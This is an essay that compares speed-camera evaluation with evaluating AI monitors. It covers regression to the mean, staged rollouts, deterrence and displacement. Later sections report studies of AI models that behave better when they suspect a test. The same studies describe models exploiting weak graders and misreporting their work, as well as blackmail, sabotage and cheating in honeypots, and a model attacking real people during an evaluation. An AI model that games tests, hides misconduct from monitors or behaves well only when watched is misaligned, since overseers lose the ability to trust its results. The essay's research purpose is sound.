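The weight given to the similar sites' average depends on how much those sites differ and how long the record is. In the standard model it is *m* / (*m* + *nV*), where *m* is the average yearly count at similar sites, *V* is the variance of their true yearly rates and *n* is the number of years of data. With *m* = 3 and *V* = 2, the weight is 0.6 for one year of data and about 0.23 for five, because chance is less likely to keep the count high for five years. If the junction had averaged 8 crashes a year over those five years, the expected count would be about 6.8, and 4 crashes would be a fall of about 42%.

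Even the corrected figure means little for a single junction, because one that averages five crashes a year will have four or fewer in about 44% of years by chance alone. Evaluators therefore pool results from many sites.

The correction has greatly changed the results of some real evaluations. Newcastle University statisticians studied 56 mobile camera sites in Northumbria, in north-east England, where casualties had fallen by 32%. They attributed only 7% to the cameras, according to York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025). The table also includes two of the group's studies in Yorkshire and Allsop's figures for 216 urban sites in Britain's national camera programme.

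| Cameras | Outcome | Fall before correction | Fall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northumbria, 56 mobile sites | Casualties | 32% | 7% |
| North Yorkshire, 22 mobile sites | Casualties | 28% | 20% |
| York and North Yorkshire, 49 mobile sites | Casualties | 38% | 36% |
| Britain, 52 fixed urban sites | Fatal and serious crashes | 38.9% | 23.5% |
| Britain, 164 mobile urban sites | Fatal and serious crashes | 51.6% | 17.6% |

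In the first three rows, the correction accounts for both the general trend in casualties and regression to the mean. Both columns of the British figures already allow for the trend, so the difference between the columns is due entirely to regression to the mean.

The correction made little difference in the larger Yorkshire study. Casualties fell from 339 in the five years before the cameras to 209 in the five years after, and the statisticians attributed about 120 of that drop of 130 to the cameras. The long baseline was probably one reason the correction was small. The police had also chosen some of the sites because of residents' concerns rather than their casualty records, so an unusually high count just before the cameras arrived was less likely.

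Changes in speed provide a separate check. At mobile urban sites across the British programme, average speed fell by only about 3.5%, which by Allsop's rule should reduce deaths and serious injuries by about 10%. They actually fell by 34.9% after allowing for the trend, far more than slower traffic alone would explain. At fixed urban sites, average speed fell by about 16%, for which the rule predicts a 41% fall in deaths and serious injuries, quite close to the actual 46.8%.

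### Which sites count as similar

Experts disagree about how large the correction should be because they disagree about which sites count as similar. The British correction compared camera sites with ordinary urban roads that had similar traffic, length and numbers of minor junctions. But engineers and police had picked the camera sites partly because speeding had caused crashes there. Allsop argues that such places are probably more dangerous than ordinary roads even in a normal year, and that the correction therefore understated the cameras' effect.

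In the worked example, if truly similar junctions average 5 crashes instead of 3 and the weight stays the same, the expected count is 6.2 and the camera reduced crashes by about 35%, not 20%.

Allsop judged that cameras at more than 4,000 British sites had spared about 1,000 people from death or serious injury in the year to March 2004. In later work on nine areas, Allsop lowered an estimate of the fall in fatal and serious crashes from 27% to 22%. TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts* reported that the change came from a new assumption about which years' crashes officials had used to choose the sites. Some official figures were not corrected at all, and Transport Scotland acknowledged that its yearly before-and-after comparisons did not reliably estimate its cameras' effect.

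### Finding a comparison for an AI monitor

The best comparison for a monitored agent would be the same model doing the same kinds of task in the same period, but without the monitor intervening. Last quarter's runs are a much weaker comparison, because developers replace models, staff rewrite instructions and users gain experience. When OpenAI rewrote the instructions behind one kind of incident, for example, there was no comparison group, so it was hard to know how much of the later improvement came from the rewriting.

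Companies often switch on a monitor after something has gone wrong, as OpenAI did with its monitor that follows an agent's whole trajectory. If a company has eight incidents in a month, switches on a monitor and has four the next month, regression to the mean may explain much of the fall, as at the junction. Correcting for this would be harder, though. A road engineer can look up the records of hundreds of similar junctions, but companies publish few incident counts for similar agents, so there is no obvious figure to use in place of the 3.

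The comparison with crashes is also limited because most crashes at a junction involve different drivers, while many incidents with agents may come from one fault in one model. Unlike a run of bad luck, such a fault recurs whenever the same situation does, until someone fixes it. Incidents may stay frequent for months and then stop suddenly when a new model arrives. A company that switched on its monitor in the same week could easily credit the monitor for the change.

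OpenAI's monitor matched employees' own reports, which is weak evidence that it catches most violations, because people and monitors may catch the same obvious cases. Suppose agents commit 100 violations, of which 20 are obvious and 80 are well hidden. Employees report 10 of the obvious ones, and the monitor flags all 20 obvious ones but none of the hidden ones. The monitor then flags every violation that employees reported but misses 80% of the total.

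A miss rate, the share of real violations that a monitor fails to flag, likewise depends on which test cases its developers chose.

Publication bias is also a concern because many of the published statistics on agent monitors come from the companies that run them. OpenAI disclosed several weaknesses in its system, but a company that found its monitor nearly useless would have little reason to announce it.

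### Introducing a monitor in stages

Pilkington and Kinra proposed two better ways to evaluate cameras. A government could list its high-risk sites and choose at random which ones get cameras. Sites that had just had a bad year would then be about equally common in both groups, so regression to the mean would affect both alike. If that was politically impossible, the government could introduce cameras in phases over several years and use the sites still waiting as the comparison. They urged researchers to act soon, because the opportunity would be gone once cameras were widespread.

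New York introduced 2,000 speed cameras in phases between 2014 and 2023, though not in random order. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025) uses this staggered timing in a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change at places without a new camera from the change at places with one. If crashes fell by 20% at places with a new camera and by 5% at places without one, the method would attribute 15 percentage points of the fall to the cameras. The study found that collisions fell by 30% and injuries by 16% over the seven months after a camera arrived.

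The comparison matters because New York was making other changes at the same time. The researchers pointed out in Vital City that it also lowered speed limits, removed parking near almost 300 junctions and began charging drivers to enter lower Manhattan. Streetsblog NYC suggested that the cameras could explain why reported crashes across the city fell by 12% between 2023 and 2025, but these other changes may also have contributed.

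Difference-in-differences removes such influences only if they affect both groups equally, and it can't correct poor data. The Rutgers-Newark School of Criminal Justice's *Automated Speed Cameras Improved Road Safety in NYC* notes that the study relied on crashes reported to the police, and not all crashes are reported. The cameras were also only in school zones, so the results may not apply elsewhere. A different study of the city's cameras, which followed their expansion between 2019 and 2021, found that crashes fell by 14%, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deployment of Fixed Speed Cameras in New York City Reduced Traffic Crashes* (2025).

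A company could introduce an AI monitor in a similar way. It would first record the monitor's verdicts for every team without acting on them. It would then turn on alerts and blocking for a few teams at a time, in random order, and compare those teams with the ones still waiting. It should randomise whole teams rather than individual runs, because an employee who receives an alert may write better instructions for every later run. Traffic researchers choose control sites well away from cameras for a similar reason.

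Counting violations fairly in both groups is harder. If the company relies on the monitor's count, agents that hide their violations will look the same as agents that commit fewer. Police and hospitals can count crashes without the camera. A company likewise needs measures that don't depend on the monitor, such as files restored from backup, code changes staff had to reverse, or human reviews of randomly chosen runs.

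Because violations are rare, random reviews have to cover a very large number of runs. OpenAI's monitor raised at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 runs. At that rate, a person who read 1,000 random runs would probably find nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a monitor had halved violations, a company would need to compare two groups of roughly 460,000 runs each, one with the monitor and one without. It would expect about 23 violations in the first group and 46 in the second. OpenAI's agents produce that many runs in about two weeks, but its staff could not read them all. The calculation assumes that violations are independent, so a company would need even more runs if copies of a model fail together.

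OpenAI already monitors nearly all the traffic from its internal coding agents, so it has largely lost the chance to make a simple comparison there. It could still introduce new features, such as a stricter blocking rule, in stages. Switching a monitor off would also provide a comparison. Allsop reports that speeds rose at various British sites where cameras were visibly out of action, and Toronto's speeds after its cameras were removed offer a similar test. But a company that switched off a monitor, or made some teams wait for one, would have to accept harm that the monitor might have prevented. Such experiments are easier to justify for minor violations, or for agents in closed environments where they can do little damage.

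### Planting known violations

A company can also mix records of known violations into ordinary traffic and count how many the monitor flags and how many it misses. If it flags 90 out of 100, its true detection rate for violations of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%.

The result applies only to the kinds of violation that staff thought to plant. If staff instead give a live agent a chance to break a rule, the agent may recognise the test and behave better than usual. Traffic researchers have a similar problem with drivers, so Amancio and colleagues advise anyone measuring speeds at the roadside to stay hidden.

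Planted cases also measure detection, not prevention. If no one acts on a monitor's flags or behaves differently because of them, the monitor prevents nothing, even if it flags 90% of violations after the event. A monitor that flags only half may still prevent a good deal if knowing it is there leads employees to write more careful instructions.

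## Deterrence by the prospect of being caught

Deterrence reduces violations because the actor expects to be caught and to bear a consequence. For example, an employee may write more careful instructions for an agent because a monitor will read what the agent does. Deterrence depends on what the actor believes, so an empty camera housing deters drivers who think there is a camera inside. A working camera that nobody knows about has no deterrent effect until the first tickets arrive.

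### Other reasons to obey

Blocking, habit and agreement with a limit can each keep a driver's speed down without the prospect of a fine. A speed limiter holds a car to 50 km/h whatever its driver thinks about the chance of being fined. A driver who has taken the same street at 40 km/h for years may keep doing so out of habit, without weighing up a penalty. Another driver may agree that 30 km/h is the right speed outside a school, and would keep to it without a camera.

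While a camera is running, drivers who obey the limit for fear of being caught look the same as those who obey out of habit or because they agree with it. When the camera is removed, the deterred drivers speed up as soon as they find out, the habitual drivers speed up slowly or not at all, and those who agree with the limit carry on as before. Researchers can therefore learn more about why people were obeying from a shutdown than from years of data with the cameras on.

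The College of Policing distinguishes general deterrence, in which the threat of punishment discourages people who may never have had a ticket, from specific deterrence, in which a punishment discourages the person who received it. The drivers in Říčany who slowed down after a ticket were responding to specific deterrence. An agent without memory of earlier runs cannot learn from a past punishment like this, but general deterrence requires only a belief that it could be punished, which a model can pick up from its instructions or training.

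### Chance, size and delay

In the simplest model of deterrence, a driver breaks the limit if

*B* > *p* × *F* × *d*

where *B* is the benefit of speeding, *p* is the chance of a penalty as the driver sees it, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *d* is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the penalty if it comes late. Suppose that arriving a few minutes sooner is worth $3 to a driver and the fine is $100. If the driver puts the chance of a ticket at 2%, the expected penalty is $2 and speeding pays. At 5% it is $5 and speeding doesn't pay. But if the driver gives a fine that arrives weeks later only half its weight, the $5 shrinks to $2.50 and speeding pays again.

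One of the best-established findings in criminology is that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. This formula does not reflect that difference, because doubling the chance of a penalty has exactly the same effect in it as doubling the penalty.

One likely reason is that a ticket also brings paperwork, embarrassment and perhaps an argument at home, and these don't grow with the fine. Suppose a driver would pay $60 to avoid them, and faces a $40 fine and a 5% chance of a ticket. The expected cost is 5% of $100, or $5. Doubling the fine raises it to $7, while doubling the chance of a ticket raises it to $10. This would fit the result from Říčany, where an $85 fine had little more effect than a $40 one.

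Another reason is that larger fines can't easily make up for a very small chance of being caught. Kockelman reports in *Citizen Cameras for Safer Streets* that police in Austin, Texas, issue fewer than one speeding ticket per million vehicle-miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year can expect a ticket about once in 80 years. A $200 fine then averages a fiftieth of a cent per mile, and a $2,000 fine averages a fifth of a cent. Few drivers would notice either amount, though these averages cover all driving, and habitual speeders are more likely to be ticketed.

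AI monitors can make being caught far more certain. If a monitor reads 99.9% of runs and flags half the violations of a given kind, and staff act on four flags in five, each such violation has about a 40% chance of leading to a consequence. The chance is lower for well-hidden violations. The benefit of a violation and the penalty for it are harder to quantify, because for a model both depend on its training.

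### Visible and hidden cameras

A visible camera shows drivers where they are likely to get a ticket, while a hidden one does not. Suppose a street has ten blocks and one working camera, the fine is $100, and speeding along a block is worth $3 to a driver. If the camera is visible, the driver slows down on its block and speeds on the other nine. If it is hidden but the driver knows it is there somewhere, the expected fine is $10 on every block, and the driver slows down on all ten. A driver in a great hurry, to whom speeding is worth $12 a block, speeds on every block if the camera is hidden but still slows down on the camera's block if it is visible.

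Neither theory nor evidence settles whether hidden or visible cameras are better. One study in the review that the College of Policing summarises includes the speculation that hidden cameras would catch more speeding drivers and so increase specific deterrence. The meta-analysis found no evidence that hidden and visible cameras differed in their effect on speeding or collisions, but this doesn't show that they work equally well. The original studies gave too little information to test how cameras deter people, and the College rates the evidence on ways of running a camera programme as low quality.

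If an AI company announces a monitor, it may deter employees, and possibly agents too. An unannounced check on a sample of runs shows what agents do when their instructions don't mention monitoring. A company can do both, although it may struggle to keep unannounced checks secret from a model. OpenAI, for example, has published descriptions of its monitoring, and later models may well learn from them in training.

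### Drivers who keep reoffending

More than half of the vehicles that New York's speed cameras caught from 2014 to 2021 got only one notice, and a small share became chronic violators. Kockelman takes this as evidence that most drivers respond quickly to a single low penalty.

The figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks. If tickets had no effect and cars got them purely by chance, at an average of one per car over the period, 58% of the cars with at least one ticket would have exactly one. In addition, more than 40% of New York's violations involved vehicles registered outside the city, and many of those drivers may not have come back. The Czech study is better evidence for specific deterrence because it had a comparison group.

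The chronic violators are easier to explain with the simple model. New York's fine is a flat $50 at any speed, and the city cannot add points to the driver's record. Toronto's camera tickets carried no demerit points either, according to the City of Toronto (2023). The twentieth ticket therefore costs no more than the first, and a driver who found speeding worthwhile at that price has no new reason to stop. Fines that rise with each ticket, or the loss of a licence, would increase the penalty for these drivers if the authority could identify them and make them pay.

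Copies of an AI model tend to fail in the same situations, so repeated violations are more likely to be concentrated in a type of task than in an individual agent. Harsher warnings to every copy would be poorly targeted when staff could find and fix the problem in one place.

### What happened when Ontario switched its cameras off

Ontario stopped its cities from using speed cameras on 14 November 2025, after its premier called them a "cash grab". The roads, speed limits and most of the drivers stayed the same, so the shutdown was close to a direct test of whether the cameras deterred speeding.

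Toronto's staff scheduled three-day speed studies at 147 former camera locations and had valid results from 104 of them by June 2026. They compared these results with the cameras' readings from when they were running. The City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026) reports that operating speed, the speed that 85% of vehicles do not exceed, rose by an average of 4.8 km/h. It rose at 101 of the 104 locations, according to CP24's *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (2026).

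The share of vehicles travelling 11 km/h or more over the limit rose from 2.0% to 8.1%. The largest increase in percentage points was on streets with a 30 km/h limit, where the share rose from 4.8% to 19.3%. Roads with limits of 50 km/h or more had the largest proportional increase, from 1.6% to 7.8%. Milder speeding also increased, and the share of vehicles over the limit by any amount rose from about 20% to about 44%.

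Staff described the analysis as preliminary. They changed their measuring method between the two periods, but where they could run both methods together, the results differed by less than 1 km/h. That is too little to explain a rise of 4.8 km/h. The lack of comparison roads is a bigger weakness, because something else may have raised speeds across the city. Some of the measurements were also taken in different seasons. Still, chance is unlikely to explain an increase at nearly every location, and the timing of the increase fits the shutdown.

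The figures on deaths are much less informative. Toronto had 25 fatal collisions between December 2025 and May 2026. In the same months of the previous four years, when cameras were running, it had 25, 16, 21 and 17. CP24 compared the latest figure only with the last three of those periods, leaving out the earliest, which also had 25. If the underlying rate had stayed at the four-year average of just under 20, chance alone would produce 25 or more about one time in seven. Only two of the latest 25 collisions happened within 100 metres of a former camera site. City staff wrote that they would need a longer period to judge the effect on deaths, and they did not yet have complete records of serious injuries.

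Ottawa measured speeds at several points in time, so its data show how quickly drivers changed their behavior. Global News reported the city's figures, which come from six of its eight original camera sites.

| Time of measurement | Drivers within the limit | High-end speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cameras | 16% | 14% |
| After four years with cameras | 87% | 0.3% |
| One week after the shutdown | 62% | 2.2% |
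| Twelve weeks after the shutdown | 41% | 4.5% |

Compliance rose by 71 percentage points over four years, then lost about a third of that gain in one week and about two thirds within twelve weeks. The most dangerous speeding returned more slowly, and less than a third of the improvement was gone after twelve weeks.

The drop in compliance in the first week looks like the effect of losing deterrence. Drivers had heard that the cameras were off, and many sped up at once. The slower decline that followed could be habit wearing off, drivers finding out late, or drivers copying the faster cars around them. After twelve weeks, compliance was still 25 points higher than before the cameras. Some drivers may have come to agree with the limit, but compliance might also have kept falling after that, and winter weather may have slowed the traffic. The replacement signs the province had ordered were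 not all up yet, so they probably contributed little.

A comparison with Toronto's earlier evaluation does not show a consistent lasting effect. The evaluation covered 204 locations between 2020 and 2022, and the City of Toronto reported that speeding in 40 km/h zones fell from 51% of drivers to 30% while cameras were running. After the 2025 shutdown, about 39% of drivers sped in such zones, still below the original level. In 30 km/h zones, however, about 71% did, compared with 60% before the cameras in the earlier evaluation. The two studies used different sites, which probably explains more of this pattern than habit does.

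Ontario's drivers needed days or weeks to adjust, but an AI model can learn from one sentence in its instructions that it isn't being monitored, so any deterrent effect could disappear within a single run.

### Telling a model that it is in a test

The most direct evidence of something like deterrence in a model comes from a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The experiment used a honeypot, a test that gives an agent a tempting opportunity to break a rule. Some runs began with the extra line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

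Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% of runs with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If tests resemble the runs with the line and ordinary work resembles the runs without it, a test would understate how often Fable 5.2 takes the shortcut by a factor of almost five.

peralice called the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and because runs are expensive it tried only the line that had seemed most telling in earlier research. The post's original title described the model as paranoid, and peralice changed it after a reader's comment raised doubts.

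The same post reports results from a wider set of honeypots, still in development. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs overall, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. Nearly all of that cheating came from two environments, much as chronic offenders account for many of the tickets on a road. In some runs the model also inaccurately described its work, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code.

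As a control, peralice ran Fable 5.2 on an ordinary programming benchmark task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. The model exploited them, for instance by doing much of the work outside the part of the program that the test timed. It seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and to be better only at avoiding recognisable honeypots. A driver who slows down for every visible speed camera and speeds everywhere else would produce similar figures.

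Other measurements show that this model often suspects it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. In automated audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made.

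Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) gives these figures and objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection matters here because the awareness score rose by only 8 points between versions 5.1 and 5.2, while the effect of the extra line in peralice's honeypot grew from 4 points to 27. Either the newer model makes more use of what it recognises, or the two methods measure rather different things.

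In one test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This is compatible with Anthropic's 43%, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without letting that affect its choice. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

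A monitor that reads only the written reasoning may miss all of this. Another LessWrong post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that tools for reading a model's internal activity showed Mythos recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour with no trace in its written reasoning. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, an analysis of about 32,000 runs of six models, found that test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than any awareness the models expressed. No single phrase had a clear effect after correction for the number of phrases tried, which is a reason for caution about any experiment that depends on one line.

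### Deterrence, a role or a clearer instruction

Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it expected a grader to penalise shortcuts. That would be deterrence, and it would fit the experiments in which a late snapshot of o3 kept or broke a promise depending on what it believed a grader rewarded. It would also explain the control task, because a model that works out what each grader rewards would avoid shortcuts where the grader measures behaviour and exploit them where it measures only speed. If the model instead became honest whenever it recognised a test, it should have been honest on a programming benchmark too, provided it recognised that as a test.

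On this reading, the model should behave worst in runs it is confident nobody will check. The rate in those runs may be even higher than the 34%, since the model may have suspected a test even without the extra line. Announcing a monitor should improve behaviour in ordinary work, provided the model believes the announcement and expects the monitor to recognise the violation.

The line may instead have cued the model to play a particular role. Language models learn from text which behaviour suits which setting, and one would expect an agent in a benchmark of agent behaviour to be scrupulous. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes research at Anthropic, shows how strong such cues can be. In a fictional scenario that tempted an AI to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than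 Claude, although the name had no bearing on the chance of being caught. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might.

If role recognition explains Fable's result, how it behaves in unwatched runs depends on what the work resembles. In a setting where people routinely cut corners, an agent might cut them too, whether or not it is monitored. An agent whose instructions describe a careful professional might not need a monitor. Announcing a monitor would then help only to the extent that it changed the role the agent recognized.

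The line could also have worked as a plain instruction. An agent told to make a program fast may not know whether a shortcut is acceptable, and a mention of a behaviour benchmark suggests that it isn't. If so, a clear rule should work just as well in unwatched runs.

Explicit rules reduce cheating, but not in every model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden acts and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models passed some exercises by cheating and four cheated more than before. Because the strictest set combined a clearer rule with a threat, the result cannot show how much of the fall was due to deterrence.

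A better experiment would separate the effect of a rule against shortcuts from the effect of a statement that staff will review the run. Some runs would include only the rule, some only the statement, some both and some neither. Another group of runs could include a mention of a benchmark that measures speed. If that also reduced shortcuts, the word "benchmark" would matter more than the prospect of a penalty for bad behaviour. Researchers would find it harder to create a run that the model treats as unwatched. Ontario's drivers knew that the cameras were off, but telling a model that "nobody will check this" may make it more likely to treat the run as a test.

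A model that suspects a test may conclude that the people it could harm aren't real, whereas a driver who sees a camera still knows that the pedestrians are. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people outside the task by tampering with software that others relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

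Believing that it is being tested can make a model behave better or worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes some models trying to pass the test and others complying more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* placed honeypots in four real codebases and gave the models conflicting goals. Recognising the test usually suppressed scheming, but some models schemed anyway.

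Results from telling AI agents "This is a test" do not transfer directly to telling them "A monitor reviews your work." Both messages imply that someone is watching, but the first also implies that the consequences may not be real. An agent told about a monitor therefore lacks the excuse that nothing is at stake, though whether this deters misconduct is uncertain.

The same ambiguity affects the evidence that newer models are better behaved. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that detecting the evaluation had changed their behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 did better because of improved training or because they detected the test.

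### Teaching the reasons for a rule

A developer can also try to make a model agree with the rule, so that its behavior depends less on whether anyone is watching. Kutasov and colleagues tested ways of doing this on older Claude models. Their main tests were fictional honeypots in which an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these runs.

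The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then used responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Both sets showed good behaviour, so the reasons seem to account for most of the further drop.

An even more efficient method used conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These were quite unlike the tests, where the AI itself faces the temptation and can act on it, but they produced the same improvement as the best test-like training with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should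 behave and why.

A model trained on cases like its tests can resemble a driver who has learned where the cameras are but not why the limit exists. This training reduced misbehaviour in those tests but not in separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice did better in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the tests, hardly ever resorted to blackmail in them, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training.

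The blackmail scores should be interpreted with care. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score, while Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. But when Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it did not trust the model's results because Haiku 4.5, like Sonnet 4.5, had shown many clear signs of recognising the scenarios as tests (model documentation, quoted in Willison, 2025). These were the only two released models that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, which may have helped them to recognise the tests.

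Kutasov and colleagues reduced this problem by experimenting on models whose initial training came before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Those models could not have read about it during that training, though they could still have guessed that an odd story about blackmail was a test. The researchers also warn that a model may memorise its constitution without adopting the values in it. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

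None of these experiments compared teaching reasons with monitoring, so they do not show that one can replace the other. A developer could check whether a model agrees with a rule by running the same tasks with and without a line about being measured. A model that agrees with the rule should rarely break it in either condition. A small gap between the conditions is not enough to show agreement, because Fable 5.1 had a gap of only 4 points but took the shortcut more than half the time in both.

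## Displacement to places and channels that are not watched

Displacement occurs when a violation moves to an unwatched place, time or channel. A driver who slows down for a speed camera and then speeds up again has moved the speeding a few hundred metres along the road. Enforcement can also have the opposite effect, called a halo effect, where behaviour improves for some distance or time beyond the watched spot.

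Displacement can happen even when deterrence works perfectly at the camera. It usually depends on deterrence, because a driver who didn't mind a ticket would have no reason to brake. An evaluator who measures speeds only at the camera will overestimate the benefit if drivers speed up elsewhere, and underestimate it if they slow down elsewhere too.

### Braking before the camera and speeding up after it

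Traffic researchers call this pattern the kangaroo effect. *Behavioural effects of fixed speed cameras on motorways* (De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues, 2014) measured it on two motorways in Flanders, Belgium, with a 120 km/h limit. The study compared speeds at five points on each road, from 3 km before the camera to 3.8 km past it, before and after the cameras were installed, and used other roads to account for general trends.

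At the cameras, average speed fell by 6.4 km/h and the odds of a driver exceeding the limit fell by 80%. For example, if 40% of drivers had been speeding before, about 12% would still be speeding. Away from the cameras, speeds hardly fell. Drivers braked abruptly before the camera and accelerated after it, so a graph of their speed along the road forms a V.

*Impact of Speed Limit Enforcement Cameras on Speed Behavior* found the same pattern among 13 drivers in Curitiba, Brazil, over 116 ordinary trips. They drove only 0.69 km/h (1.33%) slower on average around the cameras. Those figures imply an average speed of about 52 km/h on roads with a limit of 60, so much of the time the drivers had no need to slow down. The sample is also too small to represent a city.

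Some drivers go faster after a camera than before it, apparently to make up for lost time. Amancio and colleagues found this in three of the studies they reviewed and call it compensation. Compensation could make a road more dangerous overall. Suppose drivers used to drive at 80 km/h along a 2.5 km road, and a new camera makes them slow to 60 km/h for the first 0.5 km. That adds 7.5 seconds to their trip, and to make it up over the remaining 2 km they have to drive at about 87 km/h. By Allsop's rule that injury crashes vary with the square of speed, crashes would fall by 44% near the camera but rise by 19% on the rest of the road. If crashes were spread evenly along the road before the camera, the total would rise by about 6%.

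Camera sites tend to have more crashes than the road around them, so moving speeding from the sites to that road does less harm than it would if the risks were equal. Few drivers are likely to make up all the time they lose by slowing down. But abrupt braking at cameras may also cause rear-end crashes.

### How far and how long the improvement lasts

The table shows how far from the camera drivers were still going more slowly, in studies that Amancio and colleagues collected.

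| Place and type of camera | Speed limit (km/h) | Distance before camera | Distance after camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, fixed | 50 | 200–300 m | 200–300 m |
| Poland, fixed | 50 | 204 m | 82 m |
| China, fixed | 60 and 80 | 300–400 m | 300–400 m |
| Canada, mobile (2017) | 50 | 100–500 m | 100–500 m |
| Israel, fixed | 70 to 100 | 800 m | 800 m |
| Australia, mobile | 100 | – | 500 m |
| Canada, mobile (1982) | 60 and 80 | – | 1–2.5 km |

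Most of these distances are under a kilometre, and the longer ones come from faster roads. The review lists 32 studies that give a distance of influence, but only ten measured it. Many of the others report only how far from the camera the researchers chose to look, so their distances are less reliable as estimates of the camera's influence.

Results also differ on how long the improvement lasts once a mobile camera has left. Casey and Lund in the United States and Champness and colleagues in Australia found that it disappeared immediately. It lasted five days in one Canadian study and three to six days in another. In two Belgian studies, it was still present after three weeks, when measurements ended. Some evidence suggests that the improvement lasts longer after longer periods of enforcement.

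Drivers may respond faster when they know the camera is off. *Safety Cameras*, a British evidence review by the Road Safety Observatory, reports that offences at the few measured sites increased at least 2.9 times within a month of Oxfordshire's widely publicised camera switch-off in 2010. Later research found that the cameras' safety benefit continued after the switch-off, so the increase in offences may not have cancelled the whole benefit.

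### When the benefit spreads

A study of West London compared casualties in the three years before and the three years after the authorities installed 21 cameras, and also looked at the rest of London. Casualties fell across the wider road network as well as at the camera sites. Cochrane's review also found falls over wider areas, ranging from 9% to 35% for all crashes and from 17% to 58% for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. These results would be hard to explain if drivers had just moved their speeding down the road.

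Surveys suggest that one reason is that many drivers change their driving only where there is a camera. In Jordan, 85.4% of drivers told Naghawi and colleagues that they slowed down at cameras, but only 56.1% said that cameras also affected how they drove at similar places without one. People tend to overstate their good behavior in such surveys, so the real effect away from cameras may be smaller.

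Whether a camera's benefits spread beyond its site seems to depend mainly on how easily drivers can tell where they are safe from a ticket. Amancio and colleagues conclude that benefits spread more often where cameras are close together, where the system measures average speed, or where drivers are unsure of the locations. In Iran, Malekpour and colleagues found fewer kangaroo jumps, in which drivers brake for a camera and then speed up again, where cameras were clustered, perhaps because doing this repeatedly is tedious. Kangaroo jumps were also more likely on trips between cities than within them.

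Marciano and colleagues tested the effect of uncertainty in a driving simulator. The cameras were either visible or hidden, and drivers learned of fines either immediately or later. Both groups with visible cameras showed more kangaroo driving. Drivers with hidden cameras and immediate feedback kept the steadiest speeds near the limit.

In 2001 the British government required camera housings to be yellow, to answer the charge that cameras were there to make money. Many experts objected that this told drivers they only had to obey the limit at the cameras. But several studies found that warning signs reduce kangaroo driving, in which drivers brake for a camera and speed up after it. Signs may do this if they warn of enforcement somewhere ahead without giving the exact spot.

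The simulator results are better evidence about where drivers slow down than about how much they slow down. The meta-analysis that the College of Policing summarises found no overall advantage for hidden cameras.

### Other roads and unreadable plates

A driver can also avoid a camera by taking another road. Suppose 10,000 cars a day use a street with a camera and 1,000 of them switch to a side street. If crashes are proportional to traffic, they fall by 10% at the camera without anyone driving more carefully. Whether the city is safer depends on the side street, which may have more pedestrians or slower traffic.

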